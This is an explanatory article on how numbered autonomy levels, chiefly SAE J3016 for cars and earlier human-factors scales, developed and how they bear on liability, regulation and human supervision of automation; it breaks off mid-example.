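# How levels of autonomy shape regulation, liability and public expectations: from driving automation to AI agents and AGI

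## What an autonomy level tells you, and what it leaves out

An autonomy level is a numbered class on a scale that sorts systems by how a person and a machine divide a task. The best-known scale, for cars, is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which most people call J3016. Its six levels run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a skilled person reasonably could. SAE, an association of engineers, first issued the scale in 2014.

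Lawmakers have used the numbers to decide which rules apply to which cars, and companies have used them in marketing. Researchers have also proposed levels for AI agents and for artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or code. AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed threshold.

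### One crash, told twice

Suppose a car is on a motorway with a feature switched on that steers, holds the speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. A lorry has stopped in the lane ahead. The car's software fails to treat the lorry as an obstacle, and no alarm sounds. The person in the driving seat is reading a message on their phone. The car hits the lorry without braking.

In the first version, the maker sold the feature as driver support, which is Level 2. The person had to watch the road the whole time and brake for whatever the feature missed, so reading the message broke that duty. In the second version, the car behaved the same way, but the maker had designated the feature as Level 3, which lets the person look away until the car signals them to take over. The car gave no signal, so the person did nothing that the maker's instructions forbade.

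The crash is invented, but the resemblance between the two features is real enough. Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving*, a report for the US road safety agency, observed that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job "may appear to be the same" to an average driver. They also found little published research on how drivers form a picture of what each level does. (Under the bonnet the two may differ a great deal. The maker of a Level 3 feature undertakes that it will detect and respond to everything the driving requires, within stated conditions. The maker of a Level 2 feature undertakes no such thing.)

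Two features that behave the same way can have different levels because makers assign the levels and nobody measures them. According to SAE International, no practical set of tests could determine a feature's level. The level records what the maker designed the feature to do, so a failure on the road does not automatically change it.

Far more people today are in the first driver's position than in the second's. In China, an industry ministry official said in July 2026 that 70.5% of new cars that year had Level 2 assistance, while the first Level 3 models had only begun to use the roads in certain areas (Legal Daily, *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, 2026).

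### Four questions behind one number

People tend to infer from an autonomy level what the machine can do, what the person must do, who is legally responsible, and how safe the arrangement is. J3016 is a good guide to the person's role and a partial guide to the machine's abilities, but it was never meant to determine legal responsibility or measure safety.

An autonomy level shows which parts of the driving a feature takes on. SAE International calls the full set of these the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching for other road users and hazards, and responding to them, but not choosing the destination. The level doesn't show where the feature works or how well. Part of that information is in the feature's operational design domain, the conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which it is designed to work. Airport shuttles have run at Level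 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off their course, while a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. A higher level therefore need not mean a more capable machine. SAE International describes its levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they name categories without ranking them, though numbering them 0 to 5 makes this hard to keep in mind.

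The SAE level alone doesn't give engineers enough detail to compare two systems. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) puts the level at the front of a longer code that also records details such as the country, the other road users, the type of road and the speed.

The same paper describes the levels as mainly about "what does the human in the driver's seat have to do", and they are most useful for answering that question. But a level describes the role the design calls for, whatever the person is actually doing. Someone who ignores the road while driving still counts as the driver, and a Level 3 user still counts as the person ready to take over even when asleep.

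A company testing a prototype Level 4 feature on public roads may need a test driver to supervise it. SAE International still classes the feature as Level 4, because the level is based on the design the company intends to produce. Someone who relied on the level alone would wrongly conclude that the test driver has nothing to do.

SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal" and warns that words like "driver" may mean something else in law. Writers still draw legal conclusions from them. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) treats drivers as fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2, partly responsible at Level 3 and not responsible at Levels 4 and 5. In an industry analysis, S&P Global infers a clear line of liability between Levels 2 and 3, citing carmakers, above all Volvo and Mercedes, that have publicly accepted liability. It concedes that arguments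 about duty of care make any eventual judgment much harder. The inference has some basis, since who had to be watching bears on who was at fault, but a court need not accept it.

Britain's official law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, did not tie their legal tests to SAE levels in their January 2022 joint report on automated vehicles. The levels describe what designers intend, and the Commissions wanted a threshold that a regulator could verify. They had also found in their consultations that even people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered. *The Law Commissions' Joint Report*, a vLex summary of the proposals, still attached the new legal role for the person in the driving seat to "Levels 4 or 5", although someone who must be ready to take over when the car signals looks more like a Level 3 user in SAE terms.

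J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about performance, so a feature's level does not show whether it is safe. A feature that falls short of Level 4 is not necessarily unsafe, and a car can count as Level 2 without a camera that checks whether the driver is watching. Judging how safe an arrangement is requires data on its performance and something to compare the data with, and people disagree about the comparison. Some respondents to the Law Commissions thought automated vehicles need only be marginally safer than human drivers, while others wanted them to be substantially safer. The Commissions regarded this as a political choice and recommended that the transport secretary publish a standard.

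### Supervision, takeover requests and handover

Supervision means that a person continuously watches an automated system and must correct it. A supervising driver must brake, for instance, when adaptive cruise control fails to keep its distance in a bend. The driver is also responsible for noticing that anything is wrong. Campbell and colleagues describe a "silent failure" in which a car follows the wrong lane markings and drifts onto the shoulder, and an inattentive driver learns of it only from the rumble strip. The first telling of the lorry crash describes a silent failure.

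At Level 3 the person no longer has to supervise the system but must stay ready to respond when needed. SAE International calls this receptivity and compares it to the way people can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. The person must respond to a takeover request, which is the system's signal to resume control. (SAE International calls it a "request to intervene", and UN rules call it a "transition demand".) The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after making the request. Some mechanical failures also require a response even without a request. A burst tyre requires one because anyone in the seat would feel it, but the glass falling out of a side mirror does not.

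A Level 4 car may also sound an alert, perhaps near the end of the motorway. If the person sleeps through it, the car can bring itself to a stable stop, so the alert is not a takeover request in the same sense.

Handover is the transfer of control, and of the duty to watch, between machine and person. It happens in both directions, but transfers from machine to person cause most of the legal difficulty. In a variant of the second telling, the car sounds a takeover request six seconds before it reaches the lorry. The person looks up, spends most of that time working out what is happening, grabs the wheel and still hits the lorry. This raises the question of who was driving.

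Control of the car and legal responsibility for it need not pass to the person at the same moment, so who is responsible during a handover depends on the rule. Under the British proposals, as vLex summarises them, the person becomes responsible when a set transition period ends, whether or not they have taken control. If they do nothing, the car must come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. J3016 mentions such a stop only as a feature a Level 3 car may have. Zheng Fei, a Chinese legal scholar who advised the government on a draft traffic law, described liability during handover as unresolved in an interview for Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026). Zheng also warned that carmakers can deactivate the system, and could tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability. A rule based on the exact time of handover therefore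 needs a reliable record of that time.

### The forms of legal responsibility

The law can hold someone responsible for the lorry in several ways, and more than one may apply to the same crash.

Negligence is a civil claim that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. The claim is simple against the Level 2 driver with the phone but weak against the Level 3 user who received no request. The idea of carelessness does not fit software very well, so the Law Commissions define a "fault accident" as one for which a human driver would have been liable in negligence, had one been driving instead of the system.

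Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product, including defective warnings. In either version, the lorry's driver could argue that the feature should have reacted to a stopped vehicle. In the first, the driver could also argue that the maker named or described the feature in a way that led people to stop watching. How far such claims succeed depends on the facts. Frank (2026), in *Who's At Fault When Software Glitches Cause A Car Accident?*, says only that a carmaker may be partly liable, depending on the problem and the accident.

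Criminal law punishes people for offences such as dangerous driving, and a rule about who counts as the driver can by itself decide a prosecution. The Law Commissions proposed that the person in the driving seat, whom they call the user-in-charge, should be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills lists careless driving, speeding and running red lights among the offences covered. The user-in-charge keeps duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as arranging insurance.

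An owner or employer may be liable without having driven. Many legal systems hold employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, and some hold a vehicle's owner liable for harm done by whoever was driving it. If the person with the phone was a test driver on a company's payroll, the victim may well seek compensation from the company.

In type approval, an authority tests production samples of a vehicle against set requirements before the maker may build as many as it likes. The Law Commissions would add a separate authorisation for self-driving features, for which the company behind the feature would have to submit a safety case. The company could later face civil penalties or lose the authorisation.

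Reports that "liability" has moved from driver to maker often leave unclear which of these forms is meant. Coverage of China's draft law, which had its first reading in August 2026, is an example. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) described the draft as an apparent move towards the SAE classification, with liability passing to the carmaker while Level 3 functions are active. Sixth Tone reported a narrower provision, which makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while an autonomous-driving function is active. Zheng said that the draft does not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability. The maker might therefore be responsible for the traffic offence while it remained unclear who should compensate the lorry's driver.

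### Two views of levels

One view is that levels are worth keeping despite the misreadings, because they give engineers, lawmakers and the public a common language. SAE International intends its scale to clarify the driver's role, settle which systems a law covers, and save time as a shorthand. The Law Commissions rejected the levels as legal tests but still borrowed much of the vocabulary around them. They also thought that anyone who wants to follow the policy debate or compare countries needs to understand the levels. Zheng similarly argues that the Chinese draft's sharp distinction between driver assistance and autonomous driving lets buyers judge what a car can do and know what they are responsible for. If this view is right, the way to reduce confusion is to explain the levels better and state the operational design domain next to the number.

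The opposing view is that levels obscure who must act, and who is responsible, when control passes between person and system. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) calls them "a liability for autonomous vehicle design and regulation" in its subtitle. It emphasizes that manufacturers assign the level, which adds to the uncertainty about what a driver has to monitor. That choice also determines the duty of the person in the driver's seat, and J3016 does not require anyone to check that people can perform it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on legal research to report that courts struggle to divide responsibility between person and system at Level 3, and that the law encourages blaming drivers at Level 2 even when they had little chance of preventing the crash. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of those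 Level 2 drivers.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a person who has stopped watching can take over in the time a request allows. If most people can, Level 3 fairly describes a workable arrangement, and manuals and advertising rules can address the confusion around it. S&P Global reads the human factors research as suggesting that no reasonable interval exists. In that case, better explanation would not help much, because the person would understand the duty and still be unable to carry it out.

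## The first scales, from undersea robots to the Pentagon, 1978 to 2018

Numbered levels of automation are older than automated cars. Researchers usually trace them to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance. The US Navy was interested in better teleoperators, and its Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing a mechanical arm for a free-swimming submersible. The center noted that the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work at MIT.

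Human divers were then close to their limits of depth and skill, and the machines that might replace them were clumsy and had poor vision in muddy water. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could work entirely by itself, so Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank looked for an approach between direct human control and full autonomy. In what engineers call supervisory control, a person gives parts of the job to a computer, watches it work and steps in when necessary.

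To remove a nut from a bolt with an experimental arm at their laboratory, the operator pressed a series of buttons to program the arm to grip, turn half a circle and tug. If the tug met more than a set force, the nut was still on and the program repeated. The operator could interrupt at any time by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

The ten levels set out the options for dividing such work. Most people now meet them in a shortened form, which runs roughly like this:

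| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
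| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

### How a three-page table became a list

The original 1978 table filled three pages. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) compares it with the shortened list that later writers copied from one another. For each level, the table had one column for what the person did and another for what the computer did. Arrows showed which step led to which, with steps such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. A footnote allowed for further combinations. The shortened list keeps only a description of each level, and nearly every line is about the computer. Writers who reprinted it often labelled its ends "high" and "low", which made it look like a ranking.

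The original title, which limited the levels to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step", also disappeared. Level 10 therefore meant that the computer handled one such step without the person, not that it could handle a whole dive or mission. As Johnson and colleagues point out, almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if you make its task small enough.

Even the wording of a level could change. At level 6 in the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". In the shortened list the person gets "a restricted time to veto". Those are rather different jobs to give someone, and both have the number 6. (Johnson and colleagues noticed a gap in the original too. The person was supposed to be able to stop the computer, but the table had no "stop" among its functions.)

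The list spread well beyond undersea robotics. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, has published a version for air traffic control, with the comment that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were starting to appear on controllers' workstations. Sheridan later said that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

### Four stages instead of one scale

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens revised the idea, proposing a model that divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system gets four scores.

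Consider an imaginary hospital system for patients with infections:

| Stage | What happens | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors record temperature and pulse all day and flag anything abnormal | High |
| Analysing it | Software combines the readings into a diagnosis | High |
| Choosing | Software lists three treatments and a doctor picks one | Low |
| Acting | A nurse sets up the drip by hand | None |

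Software that diagnoses a patient and offers the doctor three treatments would be at level 3 on the 1978 scale, because it narrows the doctor's choice to a few options. The level does not show that software made the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, all three treatments may be wrong, and a doctor who sees only the list has little reason to suspect a mistake. Another hospital might leave the diagnosis and the choice of treatment to the doctor and automate only the pump that delivers the drug. The main danger there would be a wrong dose, so the staff would need to check different things.

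Johnson and colleagues also question whether choosing between options gives more control than finding them. If the computer filters the options, and the person has no other way of learning what they are, it is hard to say which of the two has more control.

The four-part profile has its own gap, because it does not record whether the driver has a duty to watch. The Level 2 car and the Level 3 car that hit the stopped lorry would get the same profile, since both features sensed, analysed, chose and acted without waiting for the driver, even though only the Level 2 driver had to keep watching.

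### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of what happens to the person who watches an automated system. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

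Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, and an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. The operator also needs to understand the current state of the plant, which takes time. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who must take over at once cannot do. An emergency also calls for more skill than normal running does, because it usually means that something unusual has happened.

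Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is there because it makes better or faster decisions than people do, a person can't check those decisions as they happen, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

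Bainbridge suggested remedies that depend on how much time there is to respond. If stopping is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down. If a process can safely run for several minutes, an operator may have time to diagnose the fault. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. (A car closing on a stopped lorry would be one of these fast failures.) Operators could also take manual control for a short time on each shift, or practise in a simulator. Operators of the best systems may need the most training, because they rarely intervene.

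*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research and from cases, including an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. It does not test how the difficulties grow as a system takes on more of the work.

### Testing the levels

In an experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided a computer-based control task into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both, in various combinations. Thirty people worked through simulated trials, during which the automation sometimes failed.

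People performed best when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been doing that part of the task for them. Letting the computer select the option reduced workload and improved situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), but raised performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, which is evidence against the idea that sharing work is a safe compromise.

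These results concern one simulated task. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for a general pattern by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage or if it automated later stages. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. It ranges from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to +1, when they match.

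Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, performance improved in normal running (average tau of 0.51) but worsened when the automation broke down and people had to work manually (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell (−0.29), though this result was only just statistically significant. Workload tended to fall too, but not significantly. The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions.

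Tau measures order, not size, so the averages don't show how much worse people did after a failure. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the 18 studies and found that only four had used anyone other than students. For normal performance, the tau values from those four were −0.82 (military personnel working outside their own expertise), 0, 0 and +1 (airline pilots in a full simulator). Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, gave a tau value for taking back manual control, which was 0.

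Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no difference to normal performance or workload, but situation awareness improved, the opposite of the pooled result.

Five studies of such different jobs can't show that skilled workers escape the trade-off, and they are a poor basis for predicting how a given level will affect control room staff. An experiment with only two conditions can easily produce a tau of +1 or −1, so the extreme values should be treated with some caution. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the pooled findings may hold for simple work that students can learn in a few hours.

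### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

By then the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the defence secretary, had recommended that the US military give up levels altogether. In the executive summary of its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board told the Defense Department to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy". A later chapter has a section headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful".

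The board thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven autonomous functions, such as automatic take-off and landing, partly because of talk of levels. Commanders who saw full autonomy as the top level worried about machines acting without control. The board replied that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, and that a machine is no more fully autonomous than a soldier or a sailor.

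Its main technical objection was that a vehicle does not stay at one level. A drone might hold its course without help while a person decides where to point the camera, and the same drone might need a pilot to land it. It would be at several levels at once, and the mixture would change during the flight. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, the board wrote, but the armed services had turned it into a development plan in which engineers climbed from one level to the next. (The board attributed Sheridan's early work to NASA, although the 1978 report has a Navy contract number.)

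According to the board, this way of planning led engineers to focus on the functions a computer needed to reach a level and neglect the displays and tools that let operators see whether the system was doing what they wanted. The resulting designs were brittle, working well in expected conditions but needing extra staff when conditions changed. The services, and even groups within one service, had also spent much time and money on rival definitions.

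The board proposed replacing levels with three ways of examining a design. The first looks at who uses the automation, whether the operator of a single vehicle, a team leader or the mission commander. A commander with dozens of aircraft to assign may gain more from planning software than from a smarter aircraft. The second looks at the phases of a mission, because planning and take-off, flight, and landing offer different opportunities for automation. For each phase, designers should state which decisions the person makes and which the computer makes.

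The third examines five trade-offs:

- performing as well as possible in expected conditions, or coping with surprises
- following a plan efficiently, or checking whether it still makes sense
- central control, or control spread among units
- a local view, or a view of the whole
- short-term goals, or long-term ones

Drone operations illustrated the first trade-off. Planners had expected to keep 20 combat air patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. Although the aircraft had no pilot on board, it became common for 170 people on the ground to support one patrol.

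That is good evidence that automation can have drawbacks its planners overlooked, but weaker evidence against using levels, because the board blamed the staffing problem on growing demand and did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. Its advice was also not entirely independent of the academic argument. The briefing slides for the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012) list David Woods as a panel member, and he had criticised simple divisions of work between people and machines for years.

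The board presented its framework as a candidate for others to refine. It gives designers better questions than a ten-point scale does, but it doesn't produce anything as short as a number, which an official could put in a contract or a buyer could use to compare two products. (The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are a separate matter.)

### Designing for interdependence

Johnson and colleagues had proposed a different replacement a year earlier. They began by separating two meanings of autonomy that a single scale mixes together. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which a Mars rover under close direction from NASA engineers mostly lacks. In their example, based on level 6, the computer can find the options, select one and carry it out, but does each of these only when the person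 asks or approves. The computer is fully self-sufficient but has no self-directedness, so a rating in the middle of the scale is wrong for both.

Their alternative, coactive design, starts from what person and machine need from each other. They add two columns to the 1978 table, which lists what each side does. The new columns list what the person needs from the computer and what the computer needs from the person. When a person has to approve an action, for instance, the original table records only the approval. The expanded table shows that the person needs to know the computer's reasons and how confident it is, and that the computer needs to be given any limits on what it may do.

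Some of these needs are strict, because the work can't continue unless someone meets them. Others are optional but useful, like a colleague's message that they are running late. Johnson and colleagues think that good support for the optional kind separates great teams from good ones, and a scale of levels can't record that support.

For a car that prompts its user to take over, this method would lead a designer to ask what information the person needs in those few seconds, and what information the car needs about the person. Those are useful questions, but the worked example covers only one hypothetical decision, and Johnson and colleagues say the analysis becomes much more complex beyond a single step. A team building a real vehicle would have to repeat it for a very large number of steps.

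### Keep the levels or drop them?

The argument peaked in 2017 and 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by Kaber with replies from other specialists. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Endsley, conceded that experiments on levels often produce conflicting results and that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still thought levels were useful and the best thing researchers had to offer designers. He wanted researchers to make the models more detailed and to hesitate to discard them before they had a replacement.

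Jamieson and Skraaning were not persuaded. They wrote that researchers had been trying since 1951 to predict the effects of dividing work between people and machines, and that after 65 years it was time to suspect the concept itself rather than wait for more data. They also argued that a theory that predicts badly can be rejected before critics have a replacement.

Their best evidence came from airlines that had tried to use levels. A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that several airlines had begun by giving pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, and the airlines found that these combinations didn't fit on a single scale. They changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

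The second case was from oil drilling. At an engineering workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, described how a technical group had spent five or six meetings reviewing two scales, Sheridan and Verplank's and Endsley and Kaber's. He asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, was so surprised that he stood up to check that he had understood. These cases are practitioners' reports, not controlled comparisons, but they bear directly on Kaber's claim that levels are handy.

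Other replies fell between the two positions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off between normal performance and recovery, and argued that simplifying parts of it and elaborating others would answer some of Kaber's worries. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes two more replies, from Sheridan and John Lee. Sheridan, who also criticised SAE Level 3 in 2018, doubted that dividing work between people and automation could ever become a science, and expected that large systems would still be designed mostly through experience and trial and error. Lee thought looking at automated vehicles from several perspectives might achieve more than refining the single question of who does what.

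Kaber had cited the SAE driving levels as a sign that such scales were useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the SAE scale was a simplified abstraction that interested parties had agreed on. It left out automatic emergency braking, for example, although braking is part of the driving task. The airlines had changed their minds only after using levels in service, and Jamieson and Skraaning thought it was too early to know whether the SAE scale would do better on the road.

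## How driving got six levels, 2010 to 2021

The driving levels that Kaber and his critics argued about came from a legal study. In 2010 a project group of engineers and lawyers at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) was trying to work out whether German law would let a car drive itself, and who would be liable if it did harm. The group could not answer that for automated cars in general, so it described several degrees of automation and assessed each separately. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* (Gasser, Arzt and colleagues) sets out the categories in a table dated September 2010.

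### Five categories for a legal question

Driverless cars were in the news by then, but nobody could buy one. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had held competitions for them in 2005 and 2007, and Google's experiments in California were attracting attention. A research car called Leonie was driving around the ring road in Braunschweig with a person on board ready to intervene. For its legal analysis, the group invented three motorway systems:

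- The "motorway assistant" steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch it constantly. The group called this partial automation.
- The "motorway chauffeur" lets the driver stop watching and gives them enough warning when they need to take over. This was high automation.
- The "motorway pilot" also prompts the driver, but brakes to a standstill if nobody responds. This was full automation.

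Two categories of ordinary driving ranked below these. In "driver only" the person does everything, and in "assisted" the system handles either steering or speed while the driver handles the other.

Whether German law allowed a category of automation depended mostly on the driver's attention. Drivers had to concentrate on the road and be able to control the car at all times. BASt concluded that partial automation met these requirements but the two higher categories did not. If the law came to allow the higher categories, BASt expected that the manufacturer could be liable for any damage except that caused by someone else's misconduct or by the driver overriding the system.

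Even the motorway assistant could not have been approved for use at motorway speeds, however careful the driver, because UN rules on steering equipment required automatic steering to switch off at little more than 10 km/h.

In this scheme, a system could count as "fully" automated even if it worked only in limited conditions. The motorway pilot, for example, worked only on motorways and only up to a set speed. Gasser and colleagues saw no near prospect of a car that could drive itself in public traffic generally, and cited a forecast that one might not arrive before 2050.

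### The American levels of 2013

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own scale, with five levels numbered 0 to 4, in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* in May 2013. The US Department of Transportation announced the statement together with research plans and recommendations to the states on testing, licensing and regulation. Nevada, California and Florida already had laws on automated vehicles, according to *NHTSA maps strategies for driverless car safety* (2013), a report on the car sales site Cars.com.

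At Level 3, "limited self-driving automation", drivers could give up all critical functions under certain conditions but had to resume control when the car prompted them. Drivers were to have a "sufficiently comfortable transition time", according to the policy as quoted in the IT Law Wiki's *Automated vehicle*. At Level 4, "full self-driving automation", the car drove the whole trip and its designers did not expect anyone to be available to take control.

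The German motorway pilot doesn't fit Level 3 or Level 4 well. It falls short of Level 4 because it doesn't drive the whole trip, since somebody has to drive to and from the motorway. At Level 3 a driver is expected to be available, but the pilot can manage without one by stopping. The American scale had combined two separate questions, how much of the trip the car could drive and whether it needed a person in reserve.

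### What SAE took from BASt

SAE's committee issued J3016 in January 2014 as an "information report" (In Compliance Magazine, *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*). Later editions are "recommended practices". Use of J3016 is voluntary.

SAE International is open about the debt to Germany. Members of its task force reviewed the BASt study, discussed it with the institute and "largely adopted the BASt levels". They added a sixth level for a car with no restrictions on where it can drive, changed the names, and wrote supporting definitions and examples. (They list "minimal risk condition" among their additions, although the English version of the BASt table already contains the phrase.)

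The new names can confuse anyone reading the older literature. BASt's "high automation" became SAE Level 3, which SAE calls "conditional". BASt's "full automation" became SAE Level 4, which SAE calls "high". In 2014, "high automation" could therefore mean that the driver was free to sleep, as in the American SAE's definition, or had to stay awake, as in the German BASt's.

Several scales were in use for a time. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from an industry research project, considered the BASt, NHTSA and SAE definitions and derived five factors for setting levels. The differences soon narrowed as the international carmakers' association aligned its English version of the BASt levels with J3016, including the sixth level. The US transport department also used the SAE levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

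The German BASt group defined its categories to find out which arrangements the law allowed. SAE kept nearly the same categories but presented them as engineering descriptions with no legal meaning.

### Four definitions

The levels depend on four terms, which the current edition of J3016, from 2021, defines at length.

SAE International bases its definition of the dynamic driving task on an older division of driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is planning the trip. Tactical effort includes choosing a speed, checking the mirrors and deciding whether to overtake. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering and braking, which experienced drivers hardly notice. The dynamic driving task covers tactical and operational effort, including signalling and sounding the horn, but not strategic effort. The task's most demanding component is "object and event detection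 and response", which means noticing what is on the road, recognising it and reacting.

A system counts as driving automation only if it does its share of this work on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts briefly in a dangerous situation and does not change the driver's job, so a car with nothing more is at Level 0. This explains the omission that Jamieson and Skraaning complained about. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control does react to that car, so it is Level 1.

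The operational design domain can cover the time of day and the state of the lane markings as well as the road, speed and weather. The first edition of J3016 used the vaguer term "driving mode". A brief change in conditions doesn't always take a car outside its domain. For example, if a Level 3 feature needs visible lane lines and the paint has worn away for a short stretch, the feature may continue by using a digital map or following the car ahead. If the lines are missing for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

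Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the car leaves its operational design domain. A person can perform the fallback by continuing to drive manually or by stopping the car. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to perform it alone. A system may drive well without being capable of fallback.

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might pull on to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or stop in its lane if the failure or the surroundings allow nothing better.

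### Assigning a level, question by question

With these terms, the procedure comes down to five questions about a feature:

1. Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also detect and respond to everything the driving requires? If the driver has to complete that work, it is Level 2.
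4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? If it sometimes relies on a person, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4. If it has no such limit, it is Level 5.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | BASt category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives | Driver only |
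| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises | Assisted |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds to what the system misses, and supervises | Partial automation |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within its domain | Stays ready to take over on request or after an obvious vehicle failure | High automation |
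| 4, high driving automation | Does all the driving and the fallback within its domain | Rides as a passenger | Full automation |
| 5, full driving automation | Does all the driving and the fallback wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive | Rides as a passenger | None |

The level applies to the feature in use, so one car could have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Its owner might use all four on the way to work and have a different duty with each.

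Track tests cannot determine a feature's level, because the level depends on what the maker designed the feature to do. Even if testers saw a feature brake correctly for a thousand stopped lorries, they would not know whether its maker had committed to it braking for the next one.

### A traffic jam on a bridge

J3016 gives the example of a traffic jam feature that, according to its maker, does all the driving in dense, slow motorway traffic. It steers and controls speed at the same time, so it is above Level 1. It also watches other vehicles and responds to them without help, so it is above Level 2.

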